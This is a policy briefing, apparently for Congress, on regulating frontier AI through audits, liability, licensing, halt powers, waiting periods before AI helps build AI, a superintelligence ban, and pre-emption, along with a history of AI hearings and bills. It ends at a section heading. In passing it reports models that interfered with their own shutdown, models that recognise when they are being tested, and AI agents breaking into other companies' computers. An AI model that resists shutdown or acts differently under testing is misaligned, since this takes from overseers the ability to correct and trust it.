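Auditors check a company's safety claims against its records. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer than auditors do, and Diario TI reports that Amodei compares his proposal to bank supervision. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a policy group, wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

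Outsiders with access to a company's records and staff can learn things that no test of a finished product would reveal. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A committee deciding how urgently to act would want this kind of estimate for every leading company.

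Companies may give evaluators less access than they promise. thezvi says evaluators have been useful but have not received the full access an employee has, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also asks what would happen after a bad report, since an auditor who can only complain has little power.

Evaluators may also go easy on a company that pays them. Financial auditing had this problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron was paying its auditor large consulting fees as well as audit fees. Congress responded by creating a board to oversee auditors and limiting the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. A similar law for AI could have a regulator choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them, but it could not quickly increase the number of people with the skills to do the work.

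*What have you refused to show an outside evaluator, and would you object if a regulator chose your next one?* If the witness cites trade secrets, members should ask why a confidentiality agreement would not protect those secrets.

### Liability for harm

Hawley wants AI developers to face the same liability as other manufacturers, Krishnan reported. Liability law can set very different standards, and the choice decides what an injured person has to prove:

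- Under strict liability, which Paul Ohm recommended for the worst harms, it is enough to prove that the AI agent caused the harm.
- Under ordinary product liability, the person also has to prove that the product was defective.
- Under negligence, which is close to what thezvi quotes Amodei as supporting, the person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care.
- Under a recklessness standard, like the one in the bill Hawley announced, the person has to prove that the company ignored a serious danger.

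A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows better than any official how to do so. Strict liability gives the strongest incentive and avoids disputes over what counts as a "defect" in a system whose behaviour even its developer cannot fully predict.

No court could collect damages after a disaster that ended civilisation, and even a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a one-in-10,000 chance of killing every American. If each life is valued at the government's figure of $14.2 million, the expected loss is about $480 billion. The company can lose no more than the $2 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million. Liability would therefore make it pay less than a two-thousandth of the total expected loss.

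Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024 in which courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company also risked a much larger one. If an accident killed ten people but had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million, the company would also pay for the 10,000 deaths expected on average from that risk. Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, so that insurers had a reason to inspect them before an accident.

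His proposal depends on courts estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that chance. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Liability is therefore a good tool for the accidents that AI agents are likely to cause soon, but Congress should not rely on it to prevent the worst ones. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and does not want compliance with regulations to shield a company from lawsuits.

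*How much insurance do you carry for harm your AI agents cause, and what does the policy exclude?* The exclusions would show which dangers an insurer with its own money at stake considers too large or too uncertain to cover.

### Testing and licensing before release

A testing law would require developers to let specialists examine a model before its release. A licensing law would prohibit release until the developer had shown the model was safe enough. Altman suggested licences in 2023. Ro Khanna now wants a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

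The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

In September 2026, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would create a "duty of care", requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters, which reported the talks, could not find out what the negotiators meant by "reasonable", and until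 they define it, companies and the public cannot tell how strict the bill would be.

Testing before release can stop some dangerous models from reaching the public, but it may come too late to stop an accident inside the company, like the July break-in. A good result is also less reassuring when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

Many people in the industry fear that licensing would protect the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that big developers with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The economist George Stigler argued more generally in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

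Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, so a small business that uses another company's model would not need a licence. This answers part of the objection. But a new company that catches up with the leaders would have to meet the rules without the leaders' experience or income. Congress could help by paying for the tests, publishing the standards in advance and giving officials a deadline for each decision.

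Licensing would be hardest on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and change them. Universities and small companies can use open models without permission from a large developer, and independent researchers can study them closely. Supporters also argue that open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove the safeguards.

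A fair rule would compare an open model with what is already available. There is not much reason to block a model that gives an attacker little new help. There is a strong reason for a stricter test if the model gives substantial new help with a biological weapon, because nobody could withdraw it after release. American rules would not stop people from downloading foreign models, so they would protect the public only against the risk that American models add.

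*How many companies besides yours could meet the licensing conditions you support, and what would it cost a new competitor to meet them?* The witness should give a figure and compare it with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Power to halt a model

Under a halt power, companies could proceed without a licence, but officials could intervene if they found a serious danger. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were considering a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would also let officials block training and internal use, under clearly defined procedures.

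This power would matter most in an emergency, for example if a company wanted to keep using a model that had already attacked other organisations. It would also avoid the delay of approving every model in advance.

Le Pogam's more serious objection is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. A president could use the threat of a halt to punish a company whose chatbot criticised him, or to demand changes to the chatbot's political answers. Restrictions on publishing open models may also raise free speech problems. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption code as speech and ruled against the licensing scheme that had stopped a mathematician from publishing his code. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took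 place. Nobody knows how judges would treat model weights.

Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by allowing a halt only for listed physical and security dangers, never for a model's political output. Officials would have to put their evidence in writing, and the order would expire within weeks unless a judge renewed it. Abuse would still be possible, because judges often defer to the government on national security and may struggle with the technical evidence. But without a halt power, only the company, which has the most to lose from stopping, can decide to stop.

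A legal power to halt a model works only if there is also a technical way to halt it. An order cannot stop copies that people have downloaded or stolen, and in Palisade's experiments some models interfered with their own shutdown.

*How long would you need to stop every copy of your most capable model if ordered to tonight, and when did you last practise?* The best evidence would be the date and result of a drill, including any copies the company failed to stop.

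### Limits on using AI to build AI

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. He would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, Mynavi News reported. Casar says the ban he and Sanders propose also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

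Requiring each new AI model to wait before starting work could give people time to examine it. Suppose a model takes 180 days to build its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The next steps would take 90 days, 45 days, 22.5 days and so on, and the total would never exceed 360 days, however many models were built. Real development would hit other limits, such as training time, but people could still have very little time to examine each model. A 90-day wait for each model would limit this chain to four new models a year at most.

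The wait could also shrink the United States' lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, WPXI reported. If a company produced two generations a year and each wait delayed the next model by the full length of the wait, the company would lose four to six months every year, and a six-month lead could disappear within 18 months. The real loss would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

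Amodei hopes to limit the loss by restricting China's access to chips. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he supports three bills that would require closer tracking of exported AI chips, tighten controls on sales of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

The exemption for safety work could become a loophole. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better product and research assistant. A law would need to define which tasks count as safety work, and evaluators would need to see what each model was doing during the waiting period.

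Kokotajlo's proposed cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research is simpler to measure. He would put the freed computing power towards safety research, useful products and lower prices. He also says that if a slowdown is real, and not public relations or an attempt to capture the regulator, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI should visibly slow.

Companies could try to hide research by calling it product development, and better methods could let them achieve more with less computing power. Auditors could check records of what the chips were doing, but borderline projects would still be hard to judge. The two proposals would work well together because a cap slows research as a whole and a wait gives people time to study each new model.

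*When did your newest model first work on its successor, and what did you learn about it before then that could have made you stop?* A witness who cannot name a finding that would have stopped the work has not shown that people control it.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar presented on 23 September 2026, would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules and started reviewing models. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

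The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that, after the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. A company that broke the law could have to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

If the ban worked, nobody would need to find out whether people could control a superintelligence. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it for this reason. But enforcement depends on the definition, and the sponsors have described the banned systems differently in different places. Their press release covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill's summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across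 a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

Neither description specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. The difference could decide whether the ban would cover products already on sale, because current models match many people at a wide range of mental tasks. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to what the sponsors fear, but an inspector cannot safely test whether a system could do this by letting it try.

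Amodei's objections are that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied to Amodei's essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei was asking for laws too, though Casar's reply is a fair criticism of voluntary measures.

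The sponsors have a better answer to the concern about other countries, because their bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. But American companies would still have to stop before anyone else had agreed to. Sponsors who accept this objection could start with a renewable pause and make it permanent once other countries joined. Sponsors who think superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, have less reason to wait for other countries.

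*Does any system you use today meet the bill's definition of superintelligence? If not, what test result would show that a system did?* Opponents of the ban should answer too, because a company that says it would stop before losing control also needs to know when to stop.

### Deciding which systems a law covers

The proposals draw their boundaries in different places.

| Proposal | What it covers |
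|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | For the permanent ban, AI that surpasses people across most domains (or matches them, in the summary) or could disempower humanity |
| Amodei's outline | Companies at or near the frontier, with capability thresholds that a qualified agency would set |
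| Altman and Brockman's plan | Models that reach thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |

A limit of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model is easy to apply because a company can work out the total before it starts. If 10,000 chips each performed a million billion calculations a second, they would reach the limit in about 116 days. But as methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations. The limit could also apply to a harmless model that needed a lot of training.

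A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a limit on computing power does, but a company may not know that a model has passed it until training is over. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, though he does not propose where to set them. Congress could combine the two by using computing power to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what a company may do with those models.

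A law can also cover too few dangers. Cruz described his bill as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", CNA reported. If the final text covered only those threats, it might not apply to AI agents that broke into other companies' computers, even though such break-ins prompted much of the concern in Congress.

### One regulator or several?

Sanders and Casar want a new cabinet department, and Khanna wants a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal would use the Department of Energy, while the Thune draft would give powers to the commerce secretary. The White House would prefer not to create a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an unreviewed machine summary of the White House plan.

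A single agency could bring scarce technical experts together and give companies one place to report incidents. But existing regulators, such as bank supervisors and hospital regulators, know more about the industries that use AI, and they would not want to wait for an AI department to act. Congress could make one body responsible for frontier models and leave their uses to each industry's regulators.

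Any regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates, a problem known as capture. Officials may depend on those companies for information and hope to work for them later. Hindustan Times reports that the AI industry's political groups are spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, and that OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed sensible rules while sometimes privately warning against burdensome ones.

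*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it asks for regulation. Some of President Trump's allies are also suspicious of those who warn about AI, and one ally called their proposals "naked political activism". These suspicions are a good reason to check who gains from a rule, but they don't show that the rule is wrong. Members can ask whether a rule would restrict the companies that support it as much as their competitors.

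Congress could separate the regulation of AI from its promotion, as it did for nuclear power in 1974. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had done both. The Commerce Department would be in a similar position if it had to help American AI companies compete and also decide when to stop them. Congress could also have a separate body investigate AI accidents, as it does for air crashes, so that the regulator would not be judging its own mistakes.

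### Should federal law displace state law?

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which prevents this. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei called this "far too blunt" because it offered no national rules in exchange, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Thune draft would create federal duties and, in exchange, stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same dangers.

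Supporters of pre-emption rightly point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so 50 different sets of state safety tests could cost a lot without making anyone safer. Small companies would find it hardest to keep up. A single state could also end up setting policy for people who cannot vote there.

But Congress acts slowly, and a federal ceiling would stop states from responding to a danger Congress had overlooked. Amodei therefore wants any federal law to be mainly a floor. thezvi agrees on frontier safety but would accept national rules on more ordinary subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content.

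Under a reasonable compromise, federal law would displace a state rule only where it imposes a duty covering the same danger. For example, a federal law on biological weapons would not cancel a state's rules on reporting rogue agents. States could also accept a federal report in place of the one they require, which would reduce paperwork without weakening protection.

The bill should also state whether people can sue AI companies that follow the federal rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit over a car without an airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though Congress had written that compliance did not excuse a company from liability. If Congress wants to allow such lawsuits against AI companies, it will need to word the bill carefully.

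### How could countries check an international limit?

According to NDTV Profit, Amodei warns that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with secret cheating. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which would help them avoid misunderstandings but would not let either side check what the other was building.

A limit on large training runs would be the easiest to check, because such runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could record where the chips go. Inspectors could then visit the data centres that house them.

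Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors the training data and code, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of the training to see whether it produced the next snapshot. They could check a random sample of the chips. If they checked 5% and only 50 chips had taken part in a forbidden run, they would miss all 50 about 8% of the time. A large run would use thousands of chips, so they would almost certainly detect it.

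This works only for chips the inspectors know about, and only if nobody can alter the snapshots. A government could smuggle chips into a secret site. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a very large site, but would be less reliable for a small one. Countries could also object that inspectors would steal their companies' methods or learn about military projects. An agreement would therefore need equipment that both sides trusted to reveal only whether a run broke the limit.

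Amodei's waiting period would be much harder to check abroad. Inspectors would need access to a rival's research to know which model had suggested an idea or written a piece of code. A committee may therefore prefer capability thresholds at home, where it can require access, and limits on computing power in a treaty. The countries would have to revise those limits as better training methods made them less effective.

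### Questions for witnesses

*Which state laws would your preferred federal bill displace, and what would replace each of them?*

An informative answer would take each state duty, including incident reports and the right to sue, and name the federal duty that covers the same danger. A witness who complains of a "patchwork" should name two state rules that a company cannot follow at the same time, or say how much it costs to follow both.

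*If China accepted the limit you propose, what would American inspectors need to see there, and would you let Chinese inspectors see the same things in your company?*

The witness should say what inspectors would measure, how large a violation they might miss and which secrets they could learn. China is unlikely to sign an agreement that lets inspectors into Chinese data centres but keeps them out of American ones.

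## How hearings lead, or fail to lead, to law

By December 2026 Congress had held hearings on the dangers of advanced AI for three and a half years without passing a law on how private companies build or test frontier models. Few bills on any subject become law. Members introduced roughly 16,000 in the 2023–2024 Congress, and 274 were enacted. A bill can become law without a hearing, but it needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature.

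### What testimony can contribute

A hearing can put a subject on Congress's agenda, which matters because members always face more problems than they have time for. It can also supply an idea for a bill. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and in September Hawley and Blumenthal published a legislative framework that included a licensing body. The idea may not have come from Altman, because other people had already proposed licensing, but after his testimony the senators could say that a leading company had asked for it.

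This kind of support helps to build a coalition, because a cautious member finds it easier to back a rule when a company that would have to obey it has publicly endorsed it, or when a respected colleague from the other party also supports it.

Testimony can also help a law survive in court. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, and the companies sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), after examining evidence from the lawsuit and from Congress, which had held three years of hearings. AI companies could bring similar challenges to limits on publishing model weights. A committee that expects a challenge should collect evidence of the danger before it writes the rule. But individual remarks at a hearing carry little weight when judges interpret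 a law, and some judges look only at its text.

Finally, members can obtain commitments from witnesses. These are seldom legally binding, but a committee can call the witness back. Jack Clark told the House in June 2025 that he hoped to have standard safety tests within a year. That year has passed, so members can now ask him which tests exist and who uses them.

### What political scientists have found

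Politicians choose witnesses for political reasons as well as for the witnesses' knowledge. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled data on 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They found that some types of witness supply more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they invite. Their book, *Hearings on the Hill*, adds that close competition to control government gives party leaders and interest groups chances to control what legislators hear.

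The AI hearings fit this description. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee that wanted enforceable laws heard from two scientists worried about extinction. In May 2025 a committee whose chairman wanted less regulation heard from four company executives and no independent safety researcher.

Members also use hearings to send political messages. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* scored House members' statements by how far they tried to frame an issue or a party for the public, and found more of this grandstanding among members with little power over legislation, such as those in the minority when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Her *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023) used transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to test whether grandstanding helps members win votes. Members' vote share tended to rise when they grandstanded more than in the previous Congress,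 according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021).

Comparing members with their own earlier behaviour is a good method because it controls for lasting differences between them, such as charm or a safe district. But it does not account for other changes in their behaviour, such as campaigning harder one year, which may lead a member to both grandstand more and win more votes, even if the speeches did not win those votes.

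*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how agencies carry out a law. A hearing on whether AI could destroy civilisation is about a problem. If this finding applies to AI, a committee would get more useful answers by asking witnesses about the wording of a bill.

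#### Why hold a hearing if members already know the answer?

Staff usually know in advance what witnesses will say. In a 2000 article, "Information and Congressional Hearings", Daniel Diermeier and Timothy Feddersen argued that a hearing can inform the rest of the chamber even if the committee learns nothing from it, because hearings take time and resources and a committee will hold one only when it has enough to gain.

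To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a committee knows whether a danger from AI is serious, but other members do not. A new law would be worth 10 points to the committee if the danger is serious and 2 if it is minor, and the chamber will pass the law only after a hearing. A hearing takes time and effort worth 3 points, so the committee gains 7 points by holding one if the danger is serious and loses 1 if it is minor. The committee will therefore hold a hearing only if the danger is serious, and other members can tell whether it is serious without listening to any testimony.

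If the committee gives up only 1 point to hold the hearing, it comes out ahead either way and will always hold it, so the others learn nothing. Publicity can have the same effect. In *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, Park studies a model in which members can also gain politically from posturing. In the example, a publicity gain of 2 points would reduce the committee's net loss from holding a hearing from 3 points to 1. AI hearings attract cameras, so a large number of them is only weak evidence that committees have learned something alarming. Months of unglamorous technical work by a committee are stronger evidence.

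Many hearings do not consider a bill. In a 1995 article, "Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress", Jeffery Talbert, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued that these hearings can still change policy. Ambitious chairs use them to claim a new subject for their committees and to press rival committees into acting on bills they would rather ignore. This helps explain why so many committees have held hearings on AI. The effect of a hearing without a bill can also be hard to trace, because it may occur in another committee.

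### Atomic energy, 1945–46

The clearest example of hearings shaping a law came after the atomic bomb. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings on a bill that would have let military officers run the American atomic programme. All four witnesses that day supported it. After scientists who had worked on the bomb protested, the committee added a second day of hearings but still approved the bill.

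Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee and became its chairman. Hearings began in late November. Physicists taught the senators the basic science, and the physicist Edward Condon advised the committee. In December McMahon introduced his own bill, which put civilians in charge of atomic energy, and the committee questioned witnesses about its wording until April 1946. The Senate passed the bill in June and the House in July, and President Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

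The hearings gave McMahon time, technical knowledge and a better-informed group of senators. But other events mattered at least as much. Scientists lobbied across the country, and Truman endorsed civilian control in February. That same month the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. A few days of this news persuaded senators to add tighter secrecy rules and a formal role for the military, which months of testimony had not persuaded them to do.

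McMahon also had the advantage that none of his witnesses could deny that atomic bombs worked, whereas experts on AI still disagree about whether the worst danger is real.

### Nanotechnology, 2003

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. In the early 2000s some people feared that it would lead to tiny machines that copied themselves without limit. On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the technology's effects on society. The witnesses included Langdon Winner, the political theorist whom Vallor later quoted.

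Winner suggested that small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, should examine the social questions. Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that autumn, and President Bush signed it on 3 December. The Act required the federal research programme to hold regular public discussions "through mechanisms such as citizens' panels".

Congress would almost certainly have passed the main bill without Winner's testimony. The bill was already two months old when he spoke, and its purpose was to fund research. Winner may well have helped to get citizens' panels into the law, though the idea was already familiar because Denmark had used them for years. To be sure of his influence, a historian would need to compare the drafts and ask the staff who wrote them.

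The clause had a modest effect. In 2008 federally funded researchers brought together 74 citizens at six sites to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. The participants made recommendations but had no power to decide anything.

The Act also ordered a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for responsible development. The topics included self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. Legislators often order a study when experts dispute a danger, because a study is inexpensive and doesn't commit anyone to a rule.

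### The catastrophic risk law of 2022

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, more than a year before Peters held his hearing on the philosophy of AI. It became law six months later as part of the annual defence bill, which is thousands of pages long and which members of both parties feel obliged to pass. Few members had to take a position on human extinction, because they were voting on the whole defence budget.

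The Act required a first report within a year. RAND, a research organisation that works for the government, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months late. It covered six dangers, including nuclear war, severe pandemics and AI, and considered how AI might make some of the others worse. The Act also required officials to plan how they would protect civilians in a catastrophe, and to test the plan in an exercise.

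The law produced information, which was its main purpose, but no limits on AI. A member of Congress who wants such limits can cite the RAND report, but would still need enough votes to pass them.

### How federal AI bills have fared

#### The Senate forums and the House task force

Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums in the autumn of 2023, including one on doomsday scenarios, and published a roadmap in May 2024. It recommended raising non-defence spending on AI to at least $32 billion a year, though some news reports describe that as a three-year total. It left most of the rules for the standing committees to write. Congress did little to follow up, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

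The Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills in July 2024, including one to make the federal AI Safety Institute permanent by law. The full Senate never passed them. Elections were approaching, and Schumer's Democrats lost their majority in November.

The House had its own task force, with 12 members from each party. Its December 2024 report endorsed protecting people from AI's harms, promoting innovation, leaving regulation to each sector's existing agencies and taking "an Incremental Approach", according to *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) from the Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists. These principles left the hardest choices open, such as whether a developer needs permission to release a model, so members of both parties could agree on them.

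The task force's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte of California, told Axios (2025) in February 2025 that he wanted the House to create a select committee on AI, and members were still proposing one nearly two years later.

#### Hawley and Blumenthal's bills

A month after their first hearing in May 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue over harm from generative AI without being barred by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley tried to pass it that December by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, but Ted Cruz objected.

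The senators released their framework for a licensing law in September 2023, four days before another hearing on the subject. They already had their main proposals by then and used the hearing to promote them. By September 2025 they had turned to their evaluation bill.

Hawley and Blumenthal's hearings clearly influenced the two senators' own proposals and built a lasting partnership between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat. But a subcommittee cannot make the Senate's leaders schedule a vote, and neither man had the support of the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs.

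#### An AI bill that did pass

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar succeeded with a narrower subject. Their Take It Down Act, introduced in June 2024, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

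Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the bill, and the first lady supported it. The harm had already happened, the victims could describe it, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the people responsible. None of this is true of extinction caused by AI. The Hugging Face break-in made the two cases slightly more alike, because members of Congress can now point to a real victim, though it was a company rather than a person.

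### California: from a veto to a law

State legislatures have moved faster. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and not to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules. Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it.

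Both chambers passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. That day he also announced that a group of experts would advise the state.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047, co-led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, that companies report incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers.

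Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing centre. In July he added requirements based on the report, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Companies had to write and follow one | Companies must publish one and follow it |
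| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophic harm was unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Included | Included |

The experts' influence was unusually clear, because Wiener changed his bill to match their advice within weeks. Their report also gave Governor Newsom a way to sign a law without appearing to reverse himself. But Wiener had already learned from the veto what Newsom would refuse, and the companies objected less to publishing their plans than to being sued over them. The experts did not show that the dropped rules were unnecessary. They had recommended assessment by outsiders, for example, which the final law does not require.

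Although SB 1047 did not become law, the argument over it forced companies to say which rules they could accept, and the bill gave legislators in other states a text to copy and improve.

### New York

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

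The decisive bargaining took place after those votes and produced a much weaker law than the public debates had suggested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten version drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

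The bill's author in the state assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. Spending on that scale could influence other legislators more than any testimony in favour of a similar bill, by discouraging them from writing one.

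State laws put pressure on Congress because companies dislike following several sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the Republicans' proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and later attempts to pre-empt state rules also failed, according to a report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told WPXI that state laws and greater public interest had made her more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

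### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

These majorities let Democrats control hearings but not legislation. They can pass bills in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Trump can veto any bill that passes both chambers. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

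The FRONTIER Act already shows the difficulty. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it with Obernolte and is now reworking it to preserve stricter state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI helps to build new models. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A stronger bill would please her party, but losing its Republican co-author would make those four Senate votes harder to win.

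Oversight will be easier because Democrats will chair the committees. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce and Sheldon Whitehouse of Senate Judiciary. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, names AI among her legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his Democratic successor will decide whether to continue the inquiry into OpenAI.

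*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that members have promised, which so far range from chip exports to Google's dealings with schools. With so many targets, Congress may have little time to consider whether AI could end civilisation.

#### The defence bill

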